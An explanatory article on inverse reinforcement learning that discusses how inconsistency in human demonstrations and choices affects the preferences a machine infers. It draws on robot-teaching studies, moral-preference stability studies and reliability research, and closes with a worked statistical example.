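# Inconsistent human demonstrations and the preferences machines infer from them

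## How does a machine infer what a person wants from demonstrations?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a person performs a task and a machine learns from the recording. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration. The person may guide a robot's arm by hand, steer it by remote control, or drive a car that records its route. People usually give several demonstrations in one session, which together are called a demonstration set.

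Engineers use demonstrations because it is hard to write down what a machine should aim for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Showing someone how to drive is easier than putting a number on each of these considerations, which Abbeel and Ng doubted they could do even though they could both drive.

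People rarely perform a task the same way twice, so a machine may infer different wishes from a person's demonstrations on Monday than from those on Tuesday. How much this matters depends on how the machine infers wishes from behaviour.

### Copying behaviour and inferring the reward behind it

The simplest approach is imitation. In its most direct form, behaviour cloning, the machine fits a rule, called a policy, to pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrations, so that it can predict the action from the situation. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network for steering a vehicle, which dates from 1988.

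A copied policy works only to the extent that new situations resemble the old ones. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that a car cannot blindly follow an expert's path down a highway, because the traffic is different each time. The things the driver was trying to balance do carry over from one drive to the next.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer what a person wants from how they behave. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had been estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices for over a decade. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic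 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics.

The argument for inferring a reward function, rather than only learning a policy, is that the reward function transfers better to new environments. Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function stays valid and at most needs extending to the new states. This kind of transfer already works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

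Inferring a reward from demonstrations in a single situation gives little advantage in new ones, though. The advantage appears when the demonstrations cover situations where the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in small simulated worlds. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert and was then tested in 1,000 new worlds. Methods were scored by their worst shortfall from the expert's performance, so lower is better. When the training worlds all differed strongly from one another, behaviour cloning from a single world scored 15.1, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from a single world did slightly worse, at 18.2. IRL that rotated through ten worlds scored 3.2. Much of that gain came from the variety itself, since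 an imitation method trained across varied worlds scored 4.9. When the ten worlds differed unevenly, rotation helped much less (19.6, against 20.0 for cloning), and the score fell to 12.6 only when the algorithm chose which world to request a demonstration in.

### Trajectories, features and weights

Suppose a person guides a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The arm could reasonably take a short path close to the laptop or a longer one that keeps well clear of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with a version of this scene, in which the person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at a different distance each time.

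A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one demonstration. Here, it consists of the arm's positions from pick-up to set-down and the movements between them. Two trajectories along the same route will differ in thousands of small ways, most of which matter to no one. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features in a simulated coffee scene: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to a nearby person, and how upright the cup is. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) had used similar features on a real robot arm. Its laptop feature marked out a radius of 0.3 metres to keep the arm from passing over the laptop at any height.

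For the choice between the short path and the detour, two features will do: closeness to the laptop and length of the route. Adding up each feature over all the moments of a trajectory gives a short list of totals, φ(τ). The reward function then multiplies each total by a reward weight and sums the results:

R(τ) = θ·φ(τ) = θ₁ × (closeness to laptop) + θ₂ × (length of route)

The machine is trying to learn the weights θ (written w in some papers). Both would be negative here for most people, who don't want coffee near a laptop and don't want to wait. Someone who takes the detour shows that they mind the closeness it avoids more than the extra length. Which route is better depends only on the relative size of the two weights.

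In this set-up, the designer has to supply the features. If the person is steering around a power cable that no feature measures, the machine will attribute the detour to something else. A weighted sum also assumes that features trade off at a constant rate, though the designer can relax this assumption by choosing how to define the features, as with the 0.3-metre radius.

### The noisily rational model

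If people always took the route with the highest reward, each demonstration would work as a hard constraint: whatever the weights are, they must make this trajectory at least as good as every other. A single careless pass by the laptop would then rule out the true weights. A learner needs some allowance for imperfect choices, and the usual allowance is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model:

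P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·φ(τ)) / Z

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with weights θ produces trajectory τ, and θ·φ(τ) is the reward of that trajectory. The exponential function gives every trajectory a positive probability and makes higher-reward trajectories disproportionately more likely. Z is the sum of this exponential over all the trajectories the person could have produced, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Authors often leave Z out and write "proportional to" (∝) instead of an equals sign.

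The remaining symbol, β, is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely, whatever its reward. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing any but the best trajectories falls to zero, and the hard constraint returns. If the two coffee routes are the only options and the detour is better by one unit of reward, a person with β = 1 takes the detour about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 takes it about 95 per cent of the time.

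β and θ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A person who feels strongly about the laptop but demonstrates erratically can therefore look just like a person who feels mildly about it and demonstrates carefully. Learning algorithms deal with this by fixing the scale of β or θ, or by fitting β from further evidence.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret a demonstration in this model as the person's choice of one trajectory from all those they could have shown. The machine learns as much from the trajectories the person passed over as from the one they chose. It also has to guess which trajectories were available, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, if the arm cannot comfortably reach far enough to detour around a laptop,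 the short path does not show whether the person cares about keeping the arm away from laptops.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential curve for a person who aims at "good enough" and on average lands within some fixed margin of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the exponential one requires the fewest further assumptions, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, derive the same curve by supposing that the person always chooses optimally but uses information that the observer lacks. For example, the cup may have been fuller on some trips than others, which a camera above the table would not show. Because both explanations yield the same probabilities, the probabilities alone cannot settle whether the variation is error or a sensible response to something the observer can't see.

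### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The machine learns by finding the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable under the model. The standard method comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). It builds on Abbeel and Ng's observation that if a machine's behaviour has the same average feature totals as the person's, it earns the same reward as the person, whatever the true weights are. Many different mixtures of trajectories share the same averages, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages permit and adds no preference that the data do not require. That mixture has exactly the exponential form above, with β absorbed into the weights.

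The procedure starts from a guess at the weights. The machine works out which trajectories those weights would make likely, computes the average feature totals it should then expect to see, and compares them with the averages in the demonstrations. The difference gives the direction in which to move the weights:

change in θ ∝ (average φ in the demonstrations) − (average φ the model expects)

Suppose the current weights predict that the cup will spend a lot of time near the laptop, but the person's demonstrations mostly keep it away. The demonstrated average for closeness is then lower than the predicted average, so the machine lowers the weight on closeness, which makes paths near the laptop score worse. It then recomputes the predicted average and repeats the step until the two averages agree.

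The demonstrations enter this formula only through their averages, so the variation among them has no separate effect on the inferred weights. If one person alternates between the short path and the detour, and another always takes a route midway between them in both features, the method infers the same weights for both. Anything that shifts the average, including one unusual demonstration in a small set, changes the inferred weights.

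Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns, and held back 7,403 trips from training for the test. The route their model judged most likely overlapped with the route actually driven for 79 per cent of the distance on average, against 72 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The model used a single set of weights for all the drivers, so if a driver had one habit in the morning and another at night, the difference would have counted only as noise. It still outperformed the alternatives, which suggests that treating variation as noise works reasonably well for predicting routes in bulk. It is less clear that this works for learning what one person wants from a handful of demonstrations.

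Later versions of the maximum-entropy method handle actions with chance outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the derivation and describes the main alternative, Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights instead of returning a single best set. This shows what the demonstrations leave uncertain, but it takes much more computation.

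### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations leave much open about what a person wants, even when the person is perfectly consistent. Ng and Russell called this the key issue in 2000. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives zero to everything fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data of the same kind.

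Some of the leftover ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves exactly which reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy when the environment and β are fixed. They differ in only two ways. One is potential shaping, which in the coffee task could mean a bonus for every centimetre towards the goal and an equal deduction for every centimetre back, so that every route from start to finish earns the same net bonus. The other shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Neither changes what the machine should do in the original setting.

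Rules that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different behaviour when the setting changes. If the laptop always stands on the right-hand side of the table, the demonstrations fit both "keep away from the laptop" and "keep to the left". If the laptop is then moved to the left, the second rule sends the coffee over the keyboard. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, classify existing methods by how they choose from the set of rewards that fit. Some methods take any reward in the set. Others guard against the worst one, which can make the machine too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli favour a kind of average over the set. These methods add no information about the person, but a demonstration with the laptop somewhere else does. Villin and colleagues cite results showing that two sufficiently different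 environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity.

### What inconsistency means, and where it comes from

Inconsistency is a separate difficulty. Here it means that the same person does the same task differently on different occasions, such as taking a short path once and a detour another time, with the table, the laptop and the cup unchanged. Differences between people do not count. Researchers can measure inconsistency without inferring any reward. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) studied people steering a robot to put a mug in a box. It used each participant's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a measurement across that person's trials divided by its mean.

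The person with the coffee cup might vary for any of these reasons:

- Through *random error*, the hand wobbles or the arm sticks, and the cup passes sometimes nearer to the laptop than intended and sometimes farther away.
- A *systematic error* pushes the same way each time, as when someone standing at one end of the table misjudges the gap and every demonstration from there passes too close.
- With *practice*, the tenth demonstration is smoother and more direct than the first.
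- The person may have a *changed goal*, being in a hurry before lunch and careful afterwards.
- In a spell of *lapsed attention*, someone who does care about the laptop is busy keeping the cup level, and the distance drifts as if it did not matter.
- Or the person has an *unsettled concept*: they have not decided what "too close" means, and watching a few passes changes their mind about where the line is.

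These need different responses. Averaging over more demonstrations helps with the first but not the second, and if the person's goal has changed, averaging produces a compromise they never wanted. Yet the basic noisily rational model has only two quantities, θ and β, to account for all six.

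## How much does one person vary from one set of demonstrations to the next?

Researchers could measure this variation directly by collecting two sets of demonstrations from the same person some days apart, inferring a reward function from each, and comparing the weights. The closest experiments do only part of this. In robot-teaching studies, researchers record how much a person's movements vary, but the machines copy those movements without inferring a reward. Researchers who study repeated choices fit weights to each session separately, but their participants choose between written options instead of giving demonstrations.

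### Variation in movement

Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, asked 24 people, most of them new to robotics, to teach a two-armed research robot called the PR2 to press buttons. Each person guided the robot's right arm by hand around a cardboard box to nine targets on one face of the box, and these nine demonstrations made up a set. Everyone gave three sets in one session and three more in another, one to three days later. In a second experiment, 30 people guided a UR5, a single robot arm, as it picked up a bottle, passed beneath an obstacle and put the bottle down. They had to keep the liquid inside from reaching a line two centimetres above its resting level. They gave one set before a period of practice and another after.

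To measure consistency, Sakr and colleagues calculated ten properties of each movement in the button task and nine in the bottle task. These included the length of the hand's path, the total turning of the joints, the effort at the joints, and jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes. For each property, they subtracted the smallest value in a set from the largest to get the range. They rescaled the ranges so that each property counted equally, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the sets into two groups by their ranges. They called the group with the smaller ranges consistent and the other inconsistent. In the button task, the average range of hand-path length was about six times as wide in the inconsistent group as in the consistent one. In the bottle task, it was about four times as wide.

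Some of this range comes from the task, since a far target needs a longer path than a near one. Everyone faced the same targets, so the comparison between sets is fair, but the ranges are wider than they would be if a person pressed one button nine times.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each set. Their main model describes a movement relative to landmarks such as the starting point and the target, so it can adapt the movement when a target moves. It copies motion and has no reward function. They tested it at the positions people had demonstrated and at new ones. They also repeated the bottle experiment with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into a trajectory.

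| Task and test | Success after consistent sets | Success after inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, demonstrated positions | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Buttons, new positions | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Bottle, new positions | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions (diffusion model) | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Bottle, new positions (diffusion model) | 0.26 | 0.22 |

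The bottle figures are scores out of 1 that combine picking up and placing the bottle with how steadily the model carried it.

Inconsistent demonstrations hurt some learners much more than others. At the demonstrated positions, learning from inconsistent sets cut the main model's success by more than half and the diffusion model's by about a sixth. At new positions, the diffusion model did badly with both consistent and inconsistent sets, which Sakr and colleagues attribute to its having only four demonstrations.

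The two groups of sets also differed in skill, so it is hard to say how much of the difference inconsistency itself caused. At first, people in the button task pushed the robot's shoulder joint to its limit to get around the box, and with practice they found an easier way. A set from someone who is still experimenting has wide ranges and also contains some poor demonstrations, and either could make the training worse. Sakr and colleagues call the link an association and not a cause for a different reason, which is that they derived the consistency label by clustering the movement measurements themselves. They also report that the ranges together account for 70 per cent of the variance in success in the button task and 89 per cent in the bottle task. These figures overstate how well the ranges would predict success for new people. A simple linear model explained little of the variance, and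 the high figures come from a procedure that searched squared terms and interactions for the ones that fitted these particular sets.

In the button task, people gave three sets of demonstrations on each of two days. Average success rose from 0.52 for models trained on a person's first set to 0.85 for models trained on the sixth. Sets from the same day did not differ significantly from one another, but every set from the second day did better than every set from the first. Sakr and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that a night's sleep improves newly learned movements. In the bottle task, success rose from 0.66 before practice to 0.80 after it. The robot's performance in the button task therefore depended on the day it was taught, although its teacher presumably wanted the same buttons pressed on both days. Some learning methods allow for this by modelling the demonstrator as someone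 who is still improving.

People's movements keep varying after the first improvement. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, 18 novices and 4 experts steered a simulated robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a sensor. Each novice practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. All 22 people then tried 100 times each to put a mug in a box. Among the successful attempts, the novices' average coefficient of variation was between 0.24 and 0.39, depending on the property measured and on how the screen displayed the robot's hand. For novices who saw the hand displayed normally, the wrist's path averaged about two metres, and a typical attempt was roughly half a metre longer or shorter than the person's own average. Experts varied too, with coefficients of 0.22 and 0.24 for the two measures of jerk.

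Part of that variation was unavoidable, because the mug started in a different place and at a different angle each time. All the attempts took place in a single session of up to 90 minutes, so these figures describe variation between trials. Variation between sessions could be larger, if people come back with a different approach, or smaller, if averaging over a whole set of demonstrations cancels much of the variation between trials.

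### Which variation matters to the machine

Some of this variation doesn't affect what a machine would infer about a person's wishes. One example comes from leader arms, which are small copies of a robot's arm that an operator moves by hand while the robot follows. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand in one place in many postures, with the elbow higher or lower. On cheap leader arms nothing holds the joints in place, so the posture drifts. In *Hardware-as-Regularization*, Ichiwara, Kaida and Ishida (2026) fitted each joint with a 3D-printed spring that pulls it back towards a preset neutral position.

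One expert and four novices used three devices to reach for four targets in simulation, ten times each. With the ordinary arm, the standard deviation of the joint angles averaged 20.1 degrees. It fell to 10.3 degrees when motors imitated springs, and to 5.2 degrees with real springs. All five people became more consistent. The expert also tried springs about half as stiff, and had a standard deviation of 12.7 degrees with no springs, 3.9 with the softer springs and 2.6 with the stiffer ones.

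To see whether this helped a robot learn, the expert used each device to record 60 demonstrations of picking up and placing an object and 80 of stacking blocks. A policy trained on the ordinary arm's demonstrations stacked the blocks in 36.7 per cent of 30 attempts, compared with 73.3 per cent for one trained on demonstrations with springs. For picking and placing, the figures were 53.3 and 96.7 per cent. These results are better evidence that inconsistency itself harms learning than the clusters in the button and bottle tasks, because the same skilled person gave the same number of demonstrations of each task with both devices. The demonstrations with the ordinary arm were also about as smooth as the others, so clumsiness is an unlikely explanation. However, the training results come from one person and one type of policy.

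For a system that infers a reward, though, most of the drift that the springs removed would make no difference. Suppose someone carries the coffee cup along exactly the same path twice, with the robot's elbow high the first time and low the second. The cup's distance from the laptop, height and tilt are the same both times, so the feature totals φ(τ) are too, and a maximum-entropy learner infers the same reward from both. A copying system, by contrast, has to reconcile two different joint movements for the same situation. But moving the cup's path ten centimetres closer to the laptop, which barely changes the path's length or jerk, could considerably change the inferred weight on closeness. A large spread in joint angles is therefore little help in predicting how far inferred preferences would move.

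In the mug experiment, each novice used one of three displays. Six saw the robot's hand in its real shape, six saw only 11 points marking its fingertips and joints, and six saw the same points with those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. The group with highlighted points succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, against 320 for the group that saw the real shape, and was the most consistent of the novice groups on four of five measures.

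The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on 100 demonstrations from each group. The thumb-and-index group's demonstrations were the most consistent, but their usefulness depended on the policy's input. When the policy received a depth camera's view of the scene and the position of the robot's joints, training on these demonstrations gave the worst results of the three novice groups, and the policy placed the mug within 400 steps in 46.3 per cent of tests. When the policy received the 11 hand points and two points on the mug, the same demonstrations narrowly gave the best novice results, at 57.3 per cent.

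*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* offers a plausible reason. People respond to the cues on their screen, and if the machine does not receive those cues, a regular response can look arbitrary in its data. This resembles the economists' account of noisy choice, in which a person acts on information that the observer lacks. The experiment only partly supports this explanation. The group that saw all 11 points highlighted also shared cues with the second policy, yet switching to that policy brought no improvement with the group's demonstrations. The two policies differed in internal design as well as input, and only six novices used each display.

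### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated choices give more direct evidence about preferences than repeated demonstrations do. The person picks between two complete options and never has to carry either one out, so any inconsistency can't be caused by an unsteady hand or a robot that is awkward to control.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients swapped from side to side and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers analysed 19 people's answers in a first study and 52 people's in a second, all from participants who had answered at least 300 questions.

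In one case from the second study, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants, had waited five years, would be able to work ten hours a week and was of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant, had waited seven years, would be able to work 30 hours and was overweight. About 63 per cent of answers favoured A, which made the case controversial under the researchers' definition of less than 75 per cent agreement.

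When one patient had the clearly stronger claim, people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time. In the controversial cases they did so between 86 and 90 per cent of the time on average. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the share of changed answers as 10 to 18 per cent, although the averages they list for individual controversial cases range only from about 10 to 14 per cent. Some people never changed their answer to a given controversial case, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated cases.

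These percentages measure how often people gave their own most common answer, which overstates how often their answers would match between two sessions. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76 per cent of the time, so a system that collected one answer on each occasion would get conflicting answers about one time in four.

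Slips of the finger explain little of this. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. Haste does not seem to be the cause either. In all three of the study's controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

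The closeness of a decision was the best predictor of whether a person would change their mind. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate the weight they gave to years gained, time waiting and the other details, then added up a score for each patient. The correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of the choice was 0.43. The noisily rational model predicts this pattern, because its choices vary most when the options are nearly equal in reward. In that model, someone who picks one option 86 per cent of the time behaves as if it were better by about 1.8 units of β × reward.

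Unfortunately, close decisions also tell us the most about a person's weights. Almost everyone would keep the coffee away from the laptop if it took no extra effort, so we learn little from that choice about how much they care. To find out, we need a detour long enough that they might reasonably go either way, and that is when they are most likely to choose differently next time.

The kidney questions are hypothetical, and people with no stake in the outcome may answer less consistently than doctors or patients would. But other studies have found similar instability. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their judgement on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Experts asked to label the same web pages twice are also inconsistent.

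### Do the weights change, or only the answers?

A changed answer might mean that the person now cares more about waiting time than they did last week, or that their priorities are the same and a close decision happened to go the other way. To look for changes in the underlying rule, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' choices across every possible pair of patients.

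Two models from the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. Much of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to identify the person's rule. The researchers showed this by simulating choosers who followed a fixed rule without error. In the second study, the rule favoured whoever had waited longer and used the number of elderly dependants to break ties. Models trained on different sessions of such a chooser agreed only about 88 per cent of the time. More than half of the apparent change in real people's rules would therefore appear even in someone perfectly consistent.

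The gap between 80 and 88 per cent is real, but it does not quite show that people change their way of deciding between sessions, as Boerstler and colleagues take it to. The invented choosers never made a close call that could go either way, whereas real people often did. Someone with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce models that agree less than 88 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would use invented choosers who give noisy answers but never change their weights.

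The study also found that models of different people agreed on 73 to 75 per cent of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person did. The true difference is probably larger, because the models of the same person were each based on only one session, which lowers their agreement, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, report from the same data that many participants' weights varied significantly between sessions, and conclude that the way these people scored patients changed from session to session. They mean preferences between actions, and regard moral values themselves as generally stable. The same doubt applies, since noisy answers can shift the fitted weights of someone whose real weights are fixed. Their paper does, however,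 state the two possibilities precisely. For a person who scores each option x as w·x, they define:

- *response noise*, where the weights w stay fixed and a random amount ε is added to the difference between the two scores just before the person chooses;
- *preference noise*, where the person draws new weights for every question from a normal distribution around some average w*.

In simulations, a Bayesian method that chose each new question to be as informative as possible learned faster than random questioning when there was response noise. With preference noise, it kept a clear advantage only when the noise was small. When the simulated people switched to entirely new weights partway through and there were ten features to learn, the method did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it chose questions based on answers that no longer applied. A designer who mistakes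 one kind of variation for another can therefore lose the benefit of choosing questions carefully.

### How stable are fitted parameters?

Psychologists have run the fairer comparison, with simulated people who are noisy but unchanging, in studies of how people learn from rewards. They fit models to this learning, hoping that the fitted parameters describe lasting traits that might help diagnose mental illness. These parameters describe how a person learns and chooses, not what the person wants. But estimating them poses the same statistical problem as estimating reward weights, because both are hidden quantities inferred from a limited number of noisy choices.

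Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, had 69 people play a game twice, five weeks apart. On each turn, the player chose between two pictures, one of which paid off (or avoided a loss) more often than the other. The researchers estimated each player's learning rates, which are how strongly the player's expectations shifted after a gain and after a loss. They also estimated how reliably the player chose the picture they expected to do better, which plays the same role as β. For comparison, they simulated 100 players whose parameters stayed the same across both sessions but whose choices were still noisy.

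The table shows the correlation between the two sessions' estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that players kept their positions relative to one another perfectly, and 0 would mean that the first session's estimates were no help in predicting the second's. The ranges cover two models and two fitting methods. Both fitting methods use information about the whole group to stabilize each person's estimate.

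| Estimated quantity | Real players | Simulated players who never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after gains | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Learning rate after losses | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Reliability of choice (the counterpart of β) | 0.38 to 0.52 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

The simulated players' correlations fall short of 1 only because of noisy choices and limited data. Real players' correlations are well below those, so the way they played seems to have changed over the five weeks. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the same people's scores on personality scales correlated at 0.68 or above between sessions, and their results on a short reasoning test correlated at 0.60. In a second game, where the better option sometimes switched, the reliability of choice was steadier (0.52 to 0.70), but the learning rate after gains showed almost no stability.

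These correlations do not measure how much any one person changed. If everyone has nearly the same learning rate, small changes can reorder them and make the correlation low. A study with many sessions per person gives a better idea of the spread. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,729 rounds of a phone and computer game from 384 players. Each round had 150 choices and came at least two hours after the previous one. Lasting differences between players accounted for 22 to 53 per cent of the variance in the fitted parameters. The remaining 47 to 78 per cent was variation within the same player from round to round, including estimation error. Players' reports of their current state of mind were about as variable as their fitted parameters.

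The design of the task can produce a good part of this instability. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which players learned from points won or lost which robots needed repair. In the first version, 103 people played on up to four occasions over four weeks. They chose correctly 85 per cent of the time in the first session and almost perfectly afterwards. Some seem to have noticed that the robots came in matching pairs, one to repair and one to leave alone, so they could work out the right choice for one from the other. The test–retest reliability of some parameters was as low as 0.379. A second version had three times as many robots, each on screen for fewer turns, and no dependable pairing. With 110 new players, practice made much less difference, and reliability rose to between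 0.696 and 0.989.

The new version also had different colours, symbols and timing, so the change in pairing may not explain all of the improvement. Both experiments used a statistical model that separates a player's lasting traits from session-to-session fluctuations, which tends to give higher reliability than correlating two separate estimates. Even so, the improvement shows that low stability in one task does not prove that people themselves are unstable.

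The first version of the game also shows how practice can look like a change in preference. Between the first session and the second, three days later, the players' estimated sensitivity to reward nearly tripled. They had worked out how the game was built and so chose the right action more reliably, but they probably did not want the points three times as much. The model had no way to represent their improvement except as greater sensitivity to reward. Because demonstrations do not separate β from θ either, someone who has become better at guiding the robot around the laptop could appear to have become more worried about the laptop.

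### Consistency is not correctness

The most consistent demonstrations are not always the best ones, because a person can repeat the same mistake every time. Sakr and colleagues deliberately measured how much a property varied within a set and ignored its value, so nine needlessly long paths count as consistent if they are all about equally long. Even the models trained on consistent sets failed about a quarter of the time at positions that people had demonstrated. If someone always carries the coffee ten centimetres from the laptop because they misjudge the gap, and would have preferred thirty, their demonstrations will score well on every measure of consistency. A system that learns rewards from those demonstrations will infer with increasing confidence that the person does not mind the coffee being close.

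Consistency can also hide what a researcher wants to find. The robot-repair game was meant to measure people's tendency to act when they might gain a reward and hold back when they might lose something. By the later sessions of the first version, most players answered almost perfectly, and this tendency had largely disappeared from their choices.

Some variation is useful as well. Sakr and colleagues accept this and cite 2020 work by Mandlekar and colleagues, in which policies trained on diverse demonstrations with overlapping parts could handle combinations of start and goal that nobody had demonstrated. Villin and colleagues' results in simulated worlds suggest that variation also helps when inferring rewards. However, a policy can learn only from repetitions it can distinguish in its own observations, a point the mug study takes from *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, a 2023 paper by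 Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh.

Variation is helpful when it follows from a difference in the situation. If the person's route changes because the laptop has moved, the machine learns what the route depends on, but if the route changes when nothing has moved, the machine gets two different routes for the same situation. A simple range cannot separate these cases. In the button task, it counted the extra distance to a far target in the same way as a clumsy detour. A filter that kept only the most uniform demonstrations might therefore discard the one in which the person took a longer route for a good reason, because the cup was unusually full.

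## Why can two sets from the same person yield different inferred preferences?

Two demonstration sets from the same person can lead a machine to infer different reward weights even if the person's wishes never change. Each set is a small sample of what the person might have done, and small samples differ by chance. A worked example shows that these differences can be large and hard to tell from a real change of mind.

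### Two sets of ten

Suppose that the robot arm carrying the coffee has only two routes, the short path past the laptop and the detour around it. Let w be what the person gains, in units of reward, from keeping the cup clear of the laptop on one trip, and let c be what the extra length costs them. The detour is then better by w − c, and the noisily rational model becomes

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − c)))

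Suppose also that the designer has set β to 1 and knows that c is 1, so that only w is unknown. The machine looks for the value of w at which the predicted share of detours equals the observed share, which is the matching of averages in maximum-entropy IRL reduced to a single feature. Solving for w gives

w = c + (1/β) × ln(number of detours / number of short paths)

On Monday the person takes the detour 8 times out of 10 (set A). The odds are 4 to 1, so the inferred preference is w = 1 + ln 4 = 2.39. On Tuesday they take it 6 times out of 10 (set B), which gives w = 1 + ln 1.5 = 1.41. A machine that pools all 20 demonstrations infers w = 1.85.

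All three values are above 1, so the machine would choose the detour in the original room whichever set it learned from. In a new room where the detour costs 2, its choice depends on the set.

| Demonstrations | Detours | Inferred w | 95 per cent range for w | Machine's route when the detour costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 8 of 10 | 2.39 | 0.84 to 3.94 | Detour |
| Set B | 6 of 10 | 1.41 | 0.14 to 2.67 | Short path |
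| Both sets pooled | 14 of 20 | 1.85 | 0.89 to 2.80 | Short path |

The ranges come from the standard error of w, which is 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n demonstrations with a share p of detours. All three ranges include 2, so neither set shows which route the person would prefer in the new room, even when the two are combined. A machine that keeps only the best value of w will still pick a route, without accounting for this uncertainty.

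Such disagreement is common even when the person has not changed. Suppose someone chooses the detour 70 per cent of the time on both days. A set of ten demonstrations will send the machine around the laptop in the new room only if it contains at least eight detours, which happens 38 per cent of the time. Two such sets will therefore lead to opposite routes 47 per cent of the time. Sets of 100 would still disagree about 35 per cent of the time, because the person's true w of 1.85 is so close to the new cost of 2.

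### Do the two sets really differ?

To test whether Monday's preference differs from Tuesday's, compare the log-odds, ln(detours / short paths), of the two sets. They are 1.39 and 0.41, a difference of 0.98. The standard error of the difference is

√(1/8 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 1.02

By the usual 5 per cent standard, a difference must be at least about twice its standard error to count as evidence of a change, and this one is slightly smaller than its standard error. If we dealt the 14 detours and 6 short paths at random into two sets of ten, the detours would split at least as unevenly as 8 and 6 about 63 per cent of the time, so one unchanging preference could easily have produced both sets.

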